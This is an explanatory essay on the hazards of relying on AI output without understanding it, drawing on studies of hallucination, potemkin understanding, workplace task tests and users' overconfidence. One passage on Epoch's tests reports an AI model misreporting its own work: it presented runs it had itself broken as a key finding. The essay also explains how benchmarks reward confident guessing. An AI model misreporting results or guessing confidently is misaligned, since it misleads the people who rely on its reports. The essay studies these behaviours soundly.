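# Relying on generative AI without understanding its output: is the hazard real?

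## What the claim says and what would make it true

Generative AI systems produce text, computer code, images and analysis from instructions in ordinary language. Most of the systems people use at work are built on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text how to continue a passage plausibly. People without the relevant training can use these systems to produce working code, readable summaries of research and reports that look like an expert's. Critics say that people mistake the ability to produce such work for an understanding of it, so they check it too little and in time lose the skill to check it at all.

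An invented case shows the worry. A manager at a subscription business asks an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) to predict which customers will cancel, but the dataset has no record of cancellations. The agent labels everyone who logs in rarely and complains often as "likely to cancel", trains a model to predict that label from logins and complaints, and reports 97% accuracy. The code runs, the charts look right, and the sales team spends its discount budget on the customers the model flagged.

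The 97% is worthless as evidence about cancellations, because the model has only recovered the rule that produced the label. This case is made up, but AI agents made the same mistake by default on the data-science task that Ma, Koedinger and colleagues gave 20 professionals in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026).

### Capability and comprehension

Capability means being able to produce a result that meets the task's visible requirements. With the agent's help, the manager has it, because the request was for a predictive model with an accuracy figure and the agent produced one. Comprehension, or understanding, means being able to explain a result, predict how it behaves in a new case, say when it would fail, and repair it. A manager who understood the analysis could explain that logins "predict" cancellation only because the agent wrote them into the definition. Such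 a manager would expect the accuracy to drop if the login and complaint columns were removed from the inputs, see that the list misses satisfied daily users who leave for a cheaper rival, and repair the analysis by asking the billing department for real cancellation records.

Some philosophers don't think the distinction between understanding and competence is worth keeping. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, cite Robert Brandom, who equates understanding with practical mastery, and Philipp Koralus, who thinks competence is the part of understanding worth caring about. On that view, a person who reliably gets good results with AI lacks nothing. Queloz and Beckmann reply that a track record is limited evidence, mostly from routine conditions, and that two people with the same record can perform differently in the first unfamiliar case. They compare a novice driver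 who knows to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red with a mechanic who knows that a faulty thermostat can block the coolant. Both do the right thing on an ordinary day. Queloz and Beckmann argue that people ask whether someone understands because a few questions give a quick estimate of "robust competence", meaning success that continues when conditions change, which would take years to observe directly.

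Queloz and Beckmann list five signs of understanding: concise explanation from principles, accurate prediction, success on hard cases, sensible answers to what-if questions, and errors that follow a pattern. The four abilities in the definition above are similar, with repair added because most work needs maintenance. None of these signs is infallible. A good craftsman may predict and repair very well but explain badly, so a poor explanation alone is weak evidence that someone lacks understanding.

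People used to treat finished work as an informal sign that its author understood it, and generative AI makes that sign less reliable. Few people could once write a competent statistical analysis without being able to answer questions about it. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing, 2026) describes the equivalent problem in the humanities with a hypothetical historical report. Every citation in the report is genuine and every factual check passes, but its central causal judgment repeats one secondary work and does not address the counterevidence in the primary materials. More checks of the same kind will not show whether anybody can defend the report.

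### Who lacks the understanding

The complaint that AI provides capability without understanding conflates three claims, one about the model, one about its user and one about the user's organisation.

A 2026 journal commentary, *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, argues that language models cannot think, because they match and extend patterns and contradict themselves without detecting it. It also argues that people's critical thinking decays without practice, and that collective understanding suffers when sources are unreliable and hidden. The commentary grants that pocket calculators may have made people worse at mental arithmetic, but our collective understanding of arithmetic has arguably not declined, because the rules are precise and anyone can look them up. A calculator understands nothing, so a model's lack of understanding, even if granted in full, does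 not by itself make reliance dangerous. The two cases differ in how reliable and transparent the tool is. Even a model with perfect understanding wouldn't help the manager much in a meeting unless the manager gained some of that understanding.

The claim about the user is that the person who asked for the work and will sign it cannot explain, predict or repair it. Experiments on people can test this claim more directly than the others, and we have no reason to expect the same answer for all people and all tasks.

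An organisation can do well with a manager who does not understand an analysis, provided that a data scientist who does understand it checks it before the organisation acts on it. The problem arises when nobody there understands it. In software, the gap between what a person or team understands of their software and what they need to understand to work on it is called cognitive debt, or comprehension debt by some authors. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest that medical departments may restructure their work around AI systems and reduce human oversight as they do so. They also point out that organisations which buy the same system share its weaknesses, so they can fail at the same time. This claim probably has the largest stakes of the three. It is also the hardest to test, since a two-hour laboratory session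 cannot show what a firm's staff will no longer know in five years.

### What Dennett meant

The complaint echoes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension", though he meant something else by it. In *‘A Perfect and Beautiful Machine’*, a 2012 essay for The Atlantic, Dennett wrote that Charles Darwin and Alan Turing had both discovered that such competence exists. A nineteenth-century critic had complained that, on Darwin's theory, one need not know how to make a perfect and beautiful machine in order to make it. Dennett agreed that the theory implied this but did not consider it a fault. In Turing's day, computers were people who understood the arithmetic they did, and he showed that a machine could do the same work by following simple steps, without understanding arithmetic.

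Dennett had made the same argument three years earlier in *Darwin's “Strange Inversion of Reasoning”*, using the example of a cuckoo chick. The chick gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, and has no need to know why the routine works. Dennett meant the argument to explain how evolution and machines work, and how skill can arise from parts that understand nothing. He also thought that comprehension itself builds up from such parts by degrees. As a machine's competence grows, he wrote, the declaration that it contains no comprehension at all "sounds less and less persuasive". The phrase therefore gives little support to the claim that machines will never understand. For human beings, though, the 2012 essay said that comprehending first in order to become competent was "almost always the right way".

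Dennett warned about AI in a separate piece, *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015). He saw nothing wrong with leaving the drudgery of thought to machines as long as people kept up their own skills and did not delude themselves about what the machines understood. The danger he named was "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". He held that if a diagnostic system turned out to be better than human experts, doctors would have a moral duty to use its results, whether or not it could think. His fear that machines will be given more authority than their competence justifies is narrower than the critics' fear and easier to check.

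### Four conditions

People use a great many things that they could not explain, and mostly come to no harm. For reliance on AI output to be a hazard, four conditions have to hold together:

1. The output contains errors that do not show on its surface.
2. The people who use it overrate their grasp of it.
3. The checks that they and their organisations run miss the errors.
4. The losses from missed errors outweigh what reliance gains.

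An analysis that crashes wastes an afternoon, but an invented one that runs is worse because the user may not notice the problem. Language models can present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this helps lead users to mistake polish for reliability.

People have an illusion of understanding when they believe they understand something better than a test would show. The illusion does harm mostly because it stops people from being cautious. A manager who knew that they didn't understand the label would have asked somebody. Researchers have also raised concerns about this illusion in science as a whole.

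Verification is any procedure that tests whether an output is correct, such as running tests, reading the source or machine-checking a proof. Some of these procedures require little understanding. If someone had run the agent's method on last year's customers, a clerk could have compared the resulting list with the accounts that actually closed, and the comparison would probably have shown that the circular analysis was flawed.

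Most firms can absorb the loss from giving discounts to the wrong customers, but a wrong dose of a drug can seriously harm a patient.

Some rough arithmetic shows how the conditions fit together. Let *e* be the share of outputs with a hidden error, *m* the share of those errors that get past every check, *L* the average loss from an error that gets through, and *G* the average gain per output compared with doing the work without AI, before counting those losses. Reliance does harm on balance when

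*e* × *m* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose that one output in ten has a hidden error and that half of these errors get through. People would then do better without the tool only if the average loss were more than twenty times the average gain. These numbers are only illustrative, but the formula shows which quantities are in dispute. The illusion of understanding raises *m*, because people who feel sure check less. Deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, also raises *m* over the years, so a calculation that favours reliance today might not favour it in a decade. Averages also hide rare disasters and failures that strike many institutions on the same day, so a hospital or a bank cannot plan on averages alone.

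The claim is weaker if any link fails. If hidden errors become very rare, or if easy checks catch nearly all of them, it matters much less how well users judge their own understanding. But a link that fails for one kind of work may hold for another, since a computer can check a formal proof line by line and no comparable check exists for a strategy memo. The following sections examine each link, then the objection that people have always relied on things they don't understand.

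### Terms for the evidence

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong when the person could have avoided the error. It is a behavior, so it differs from trust, which is an attitude. A person can doubt a system and still accept its output to save time. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts insecure code from a model despite having the expertise to act differently. A user with no means of finding the flaw is not over-relying, because that user could not have avoided the error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure trust and reliance, defines over-reliance more simply as accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

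The same paper warns experimenters that if an AI system is right 95% of the time, people who accept all its advice will score 95% and look like excellent judges, even though they are merely complying. Appropriate reliance, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* defines it, requires people to tell correct from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. The overall score alone cannot show whether they did this, and the cases that matter are the ones where the AI was wrong.

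Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who feels 80% sure of each of a hundred answers and gets eighty right is well calibrated. People can be well calibrated about the AI's accuracy but badly calibrated about their own understanding of its output, so it matters which of these a study measured.

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task while the AI is available, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does such a task once the AI is taken away. A trainee's assisted reports may improve every month while the trainee's ability to write one alone stays the same or declines. Much may depend on whether the person delegates, which means handing the AI the substance of a task, or only asks it for explanations or hints. A fall in unassisted performance does not imply over-reliance, which means accepting wrong output. Someone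 who relied for years on a tool that never erred would have accepted no wrong output, but could still be unable to do the task without it.

### Use at work in late 2026

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on web surveys of a random sample of workers, reports that in August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI at work daily, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use ranged from 8% in the lowest sector to 29% in finance and 44% in technology. Among users in the second quarter, 51% used AI for writing and editing, 49% for search or research, 39% for general help with problems, 18% for data analysis and 16% for coding, according to Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026). In the most common uses, a mistake such as a wrong sentence in a report produces no error message, whereas wrong code at least sometimes fails to run.

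## How much the models understand, and what their errors look like

A wrong date in an AI-written report looks just like a right one because of how developers train language models. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate the patterns in a huge body of text. During post-training, developers then adjust it with graded answers and human ratings. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining produces plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, and that post-training rewards models for stating them confidently.

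### Why errors read as well as facts

Large models master spelling and grammar because these follow rules that show up in nearly every sentence of the training text. Birthdays follow no rule, so if a private person's birthday appears once in the training text or not at all, the model has little basis for an answer. It can still write a grammatically perfect sentence with a plausible date in it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

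Cleaning up the training text would not solve this. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even when every sentence in the text is true, by comparing the task of generating statements with the task of sorting them. Suppose that there are *V* valid statements of some kind and *E* plausible false ones. Make a test set in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are false ones picked at random. Then use the model as a sorter, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. If the sorter gets a share *s* of the test set wrong, the share of falsehoods in what the model generates is at least

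2*s* − *V*/*E* − *δ*,

where *δ* is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the probability they have in the training distribution.

The proof considers the sorter's two kinds of error. When the sorter accepts a false statement, the model has given that statement a probability above 1/*E*, so the model will generate it at least that often. When the sorter rejects true statements, a well-calibrated model must still place about the same total probability on the rejected statements as the training distribution does. If few of those statements are true, most of that probability falls on false ones. Birthdays have 364 wrong dates for every right one, and no sorter can do well on dates missing from the training text. Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could improve its training score by rescaling its probabilities.

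Kalai and colleagues also use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how often such errors should occur. The share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong after pretraining alone. It will seldom be wrong about Einstein's birthday, which appears many times.

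None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it combined a database of questions and answers with a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucinating on every input, but that proof counts any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination. The two results are compatible because a system that cannot answer everything correctly could still decline to answer.

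### Why models guess

Models decline to answer less often than they should, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests on which developers compete. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know", and guessing scores better on average however small the chance is. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such tests, a model that always signals its uncertainty ranks below an otherwise identical model that guesses when unsure.

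They propose printing a confidence threshold *t* in the question and taking *t*/(1 − *t*) points off for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). The 30% guess now loses 1.8 points on average, so the model does better to decline, while an answer with an 80% chance still gains 0.2.

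Training on human ratings also encourages confident, fluent answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how raters often prefer such answers to hedged ones, and how the reward model, a second model trained to predict the ratings, learns this preference. Post-training then steers the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Fluency is already a weak sign of correctness when it comes only from imitating text, and training for it directly makes it weaker.

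Models often contain information about how reliable their answers are. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answer is correct. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before post-training with reinforcement learning, and matched it less closely afterwards. So at least some confident falsehoods come from what developers reward, and better scoring could reduce them.

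### Good explanations, bad applications

Besides stating false facts, a model can handle a concept well in one question and badly in the next. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models which learn directly from expert-like output can learn to produce it without the understanding that people need first. The experiments compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and crowd workers on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summarising and commonsense reasoning. Each task had one version that required a written response and another that required a choice from a list. On ten of the datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but did worse than people at choosing, and on seven both models did. In one summarising task, people were accurate whether the wrong options were obvious or subtle, while GPT-4 chose the right summary every time when they were obvious but only 19% of the time when they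 were subtle.

The same researchers asked models questions about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years "sketching designs" for a house, then said the friends had sketched only one design. This part of the study is weaker because the researchers assumed, without testing, that people could answer such questions about their own stories. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest.

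Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked whether tests designed for people can show that a model understands a concept. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake with every haiku, so a few good questions will expose it. The researchers use "keystone" for a minimal set of questions that a person can answer all correctly only by understanding the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still has the concept wrong.

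"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could define and then apply 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of those that asked for an edit to an existing one. They also gave wrong answers to about 27% of the yes-or-no questions about whether an example fit the concept, which the paper reports as 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that they did not.

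Mancoridis and colleagues also had models generate an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judge whether the example was valid. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1, which like o3-mini works through a problem in writing before it answers, scored 0.04. It still failed 52% of the editing tasks, so high consistency does not guarantee correct answers.

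The main gap in the study is the lack of a human control group. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, but plenty of students can recite a definition they cannot use. They partly met this objection by requiring several correct applications as well as the definition, and under that stricter requirement performance on further questions was only modestly better. Newer models have since replaced all seven that were tested, so these rates can't be taken as error rates for 2026.

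The study still gives users a reason to be careful about how they test a model. The quick questioning that Queloz and Beckmann defend works on people because a person who has one ability usually has certain others. The manager with the circular customer analysis could have asked the agent why a label built from logins makes the accuracy figure worthless and received a perfect explanation, but the analysis would still have been circular.

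### The unit distance result

Failures at rhyme are hard to reconcile with what models have since done in mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2*n*. Erdős knew that other arrangements do slightly better, but he conjectured that none could beat *n* by a fixed power. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the proof shows that for some fixed *ε* above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+*ε*) such pairs. People ran the model and checked the proof, but the proof's only listed author is OpenAI.

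The Fields medalist Tim Gowers called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics", and the mathematician Daniel Litt called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported two reservations: the model used known tools, though apparently nobody had applied them to this problem, and several experts thought a proof of the conjecture would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample. The first reservation is minor, because most human mathematics also applies known tools to new problems. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told the magazine that AIs can work for longer "in more treacherous waters than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed".

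Anyone who claims that models only appear to reason has to explain this result. A long proof fails if any step fails, however plausible it sounds. People also treat success on hard cases as one sign that someone understands.

The result does not refute Mancoridis and colleagues, however. They claimed that a model's success on one kind of question is poor evidence about how it will do on another kind, and a brilliant proof is success on one kind of question. Both sides can accept all the findings so far and still disagree about whether the odd failures will disappear as models improve. Some of them already have. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered two or three in each of ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Models receive text in chunks such as "D/EEP/SEE/K", so the mistake had a specific cause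 that step-by-step work could overcome, which is why a silly error today is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

### Uneven results on ordinary work

Mollick (2026) wrote in November, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, that the unevenness of the best models "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes it harder to describe. The research group Epoch AI has tried to measure this unevenness by giving models its own staff's work to do.

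Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about the same background information as a new employee, one attempt at each task, and no human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. They stress that 65% is still a failure, since Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece. The leading models did best on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and fell short on open-ended ones, such as designing an informative experiment or interpreting its results.

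*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports another test of six models, this time including the two in its title. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

These are a few tasks from one demanding organisation, and a single attempt without feedback is a harsher test than most office work. But models have also shown weakness in other recent tests, on tasks that call for judgment. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt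 achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time.

### Whether a user can find the errors

People can decide whether to rely on a model without settling whether it understands anything, because the risk depends on how often it makes errors, how serious they are, and how easy they are to find. A model with no understanding would be safe to use if its errors were very rare, obvious, or confined to places where the user knew to look. If a model's few errors were serious and well hidden, its output would need checking even if it had deep understanding.

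Two of Epoch's examples show how much it matters whether an error is visible. Asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart so cluttered that anyone could see it needed work. Hong and colleagues also describe how GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment on other models, limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader of that report would see a clear result with a percentage attached, and would find the mistake only by asking why so many runs had returned no answer.

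Errors follow some patterns that a user can learn. Models are more likely to get a fact wrong if few people have written about it, at least when they work from memory, and more likely to make mistakes on open-ended tasks than on well-defined ones. Benchmark rankings are less helpful, since even the two models that lead Epoch's index fell short on Epoch's everyday work.

Such patterns are more useful the more reliable they are. Suppose ten of a firm's hundred AI-written reports contain a serious error. If all ten are among the twenty reports that involve open-ended judgment, and the firm knows this, its staff can read those twenty closely and skim the rest. If the errors could be anywhere, the staff must read all hundred closely or let some errors through. The second situation is more likely when models fail in ways no human would, because reviewers learn where to expect mistakes from years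 of reading other people's work.

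## Why people overrate their own grasp of what AI gives them

Psychologists knew long before chatbots that people tend to overestimate how well they understand things. The evidence is mixed on whether AI makes this worse. In one large experiment, people who used ChatGPT overestimated their test scores about as much as people who worked alone, but they were more confident in their wrong answers.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

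In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday things such as zippers and speedometers, write the fullest explanation they could, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Someone who has used zippers for decades starts to explain how the slider joins the two rows of teeth and soon runs out of things to say. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate of one's own understanding the illusion of explanatory depth.

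They suggested that people mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it works, and that people notice its visible parts and overlook the hidden ones. Both mistakes are easy to make with AI output. The manager with the circular customer analysis knew what the model was for and could see the charts and the accuracy figure, but the label that made the figure worthless was hidden in the code. The illusion doesn't seem to affect all knowledge. People do not lower their ratings of their own understanding after explaining how to bake chocolate chip cookies, and they judge fairly well whether they know a country's capital.

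In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) repeated the procedure in three preregistered experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people. People's ratings of their own understanding fell every time, but they also fell for things people had not tried to explain. After struggling to explain how a zipper works, for instance, people also rated their understanding of how snow forms lower. In the second experiment, a control group that only copied out a description of a room also lowered its ratings, by about half as much as the people who wrote explanations. Part of the classic effect therefore comes from answering the same question twice. The rest comes from trying to explain something, though it may reflect a general loss of confidence more than the discovery of a particular gap.

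In a well-known extension of this work, Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people became more moderate about political policies after trying to explain how the policies would work. FORRT's replication database entry *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* lists two failed attempts to repeat the finding. So people who discover that they understand less than they thought may still hold the same opinions, and AI users who make the same discovery may not start checking its output more.

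### Searching the internet

*Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reported nine experiments on how looking up explanations online affects people's estimates of their own knowledge. In the basic design, some people searched online for explanations and others did not, and then everyone rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated topics. The people who had searched rated themselves higher, although their searches had taught them nothing about those topics. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for their own understanding of it.

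The experiments did not measure how well people could answer the questions, so they could not show that the higher ratings were too high. Mattes and Pieschl (2022) pointed this out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* and collected the answers. They had 166 people explain things such as why Swiss cheese has holes, sometimes with the internet and sometimes without, and two raters scored the explanations without knowing which were which. Before writing, people overestimated their answers by 0.60 points on a seven-point scale when they had the internet and by 0.25 points when they did not. The difference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it reached the usual threshold of significance only with a one-sided test.

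Eliseev and Marsh (2023) also found the effect in four experiments, reported in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. The effect has therefore replicated in more than one laboratory, but it is likely to be modest in studies that compare confidence with performance.

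Mattes and Pieschl found that showing people the scoring scheme the raters would use partly corrected their judgments of their own answers. Some of the overestimation evidently came from not knowing what a good explanation has to contain. People who use AI for work outside their training often lack that knowledge too, since they have no scoring scheme for a statistical analysis or a legal memo.

*Information without knowledge*, by Fisher, Smiley and Grillo, is the study of online search that comes closest to the worry about AI. In five experiments, people prepared for a quiz either by searching online or by receiving the same information directly. Those who searched did worse on the quiz but were at least as confident as the others that they had mastered the material.

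### Law-school problems with ChatGPT

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports the most cited experiments on how people judge their own work with a chatbot. Participants worked on 20 logical reasoning problems from the American Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) open beside the questions, and had to send it at least one message per problem. After each answer they rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and at the end they estimated how many problems they had got right.

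In the first study, 246 people using ChatGPT solved 13.0 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.5. Other researchers had earlier tested 3,543 people without AI, who averaged 9.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than the people using it. About 59% of participants described relying on ChatGPT heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer.

The second study is more informative because Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own comparison group, which did not use AI. They also promised everyone a bonus for an accurate estimate.

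| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Average confidence in right answers | 86 | 78 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | 83 | 73 |

The groups with and without ChatGPT overestimated themselves by almost the same amount, although Aalto University's press statement on this research is titled *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 problems and their estimates by 3.5, so it barely changed how overconfident they were.

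The last row is more worrying. People with ChatGPT gave fewer wrong answers than people without it, about 6.7 against 10.3, but were ten points more confident in their wrong answers. Anyone who decides what to check by how doubtful they feel would be less likely to recheck them.

These experiments measured people's confidence in the score they achieved with ChatGPT. They did not test comprehension, because nobody had to explain an answer or solve a similar problem alone. People may have been wrong mainly about ChatGPT's ability. Participants in the first study thought afterwards that it would solve 17.7 of the problems alone, about four more than it did. GPT-4o is also long out of date. If people copied answers from a newer model that solved 19 of the 20 problems, the same estimate of 17 would be too low, although they would understand the problems no better.

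### An example of calibration

Take a participant with roughly the averages of the ChatGPT group, who gets 13 answers right and 7 wrong and has a confidence of 86 in each right answer and 83 in each wrong one. Read as percentages, these ratings give an average confidence of

(13 × 86 + 7 × 83) / 20 ≈ 85%.

The participant was right 13 times out of 20, or 65% of the time, and is therefore overconfident by 20 points.

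If the participant subtracts 20 from every rating, that error disappears, because average confidence then matches average accuracy. But the ratings are now 66 for right answers and 63 for wrong ones, so they give hardly any help in finding the seven mistakes. A general warning that AI makes errors can at best have the same effect, lowering confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

To find the mistakes, people need what psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. One measure of it is how often a person's confidence is higher for a random one of their right answers than for a random one of their wrong answers. In the second study, this happened 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it, compared with 50% expected by chance.

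Suppose the participant has time to recheck five answers. Five chosen at random would include 1.75 of the seven mistakes on average. The five the participant felt least sure of would include about 2.4, if confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones. With perfect sensitivity, all five would be mistakes. So *m*, the share of hidden errors that get through in the earlier formula, stays high when people choose what to check by how sure they feel.

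### The Dunning-Kruger reading

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of weak performers to overestimate themselves the most. In the original 1999 experiments, students in the bottom quarter placed themselves on average at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high, according to *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026). Commentators often say that AI amplifies this effect by letting unskilled people produce impressive work.

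Fernandes and colleagues found otherwise, though their result needs some unpacking. A gap between weak and strong performers can arise even if weak performers have no special blindness. If everybody guesses about 15 out of 20 whatever they scored, those who scored lowest will overestimate the most. To describe such patterns, the researchers fitted a model in which a person with skill *θ* gets a share Φ(*θ*) of the problems right but believes the share to be

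Φ((*θ* + *b*) / *σ*).

Here Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The bias *b* raises everyone's estimate. The noise *σ* measures how poorly people's estimates follow their skill, and a Dunning-Kruger pattern requires *σ* above 1. In the second study *σ* was 1.53 without AI, so only about two thirds of a difference in skill carried over into self-estimates. With ChatGPT it was 1.13, which the researchers could not distinguish from 1, and they concluded that AI use had removed the effect.

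"Removed" is too strong, because the raw scores still show weaker performers overestimating themselves more. In the first study, the lowest-scoring quarter of ChatGPT users overestimated their scores by 4.5 problems and the highest-scoring quarter by 1.7. The second study also found a larger overestimate at the bottom. Scores with ChatGPT bunched around 14, so people had little difference in performance to misjudge. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people "equally skilled yet unaware of their performance". These results don't support the idea that AI widens the gap between weak and strong performers.

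A second popular version reverses the effect. Hudson wrote in *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* that the people who knew most about AI were the most overconfident. In both studies, people's technical understanding of AI did correlate with their overestimate, but only weakly, at about 0.2, which accounts for some 4% of the variation. People also rated their own technical understanding, and those who rate themselves generously on one measure may do so on another.

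Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues for dropping the metaphor of a single curve of confidence against skill, because when people work with AI, their output, the understanding behind it, their assessment of their own ability, and their calibration can move separately. Koch expects output to rise much more than understanding, self-assessment to rise along with output, and calibration to stay the same or get worse.

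In the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, scores and self-estimates rose by nearly the same amount, which fits the prediction about self-assessment very closely. The overestimate stayed about the same, which fits the milder prediction about calibration but not a diagram in Koch's paper that shows the overestimate growing with AI. That diagram follows the first study, whose comparison group came from another research team. Neither study measured understanding, so neither can test the prediction about it.

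Koch's paper synthesizes other people's work and contains no new data. Its four-way distinction is still useful for reading this literature, because people often mistake a finding about one of the four for a finding about another.

### Confidence and measured learning

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, measured understanding. They randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students at European universities, to one of four chatbots that ran on the same model. The standard chatbot gave a single full answer, as ChatGPT would. The second asked users to explain its answer in their own words, then corrected them. The third raised counterarguments and likely misconceptions. The fourth gave hints and prompted users to think about the next step. It ignored requests for the final answer, but users could press a button to see the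 solution.

Each participant spent 6 to 8 minutes learning an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes on a logic puzzle about coins and a balance scale. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, and a researcher graded the answer.

Users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but they scored the lowest of the four groups on both the concept (1.90 out of 3) and the puzzle (1.40 out of 4). People who had to explain the concept back scored higher on it, at 2.36, yet rated their understanding lower, at 4.32. Guided hints produced the largest gain. That group beat the standard chatbot's users on the puzzle by more than one standard deviation, although its typical user never pressed the button for hints or the one for the solution. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the four chatbots, even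 though the standard chatbot's users learned least.

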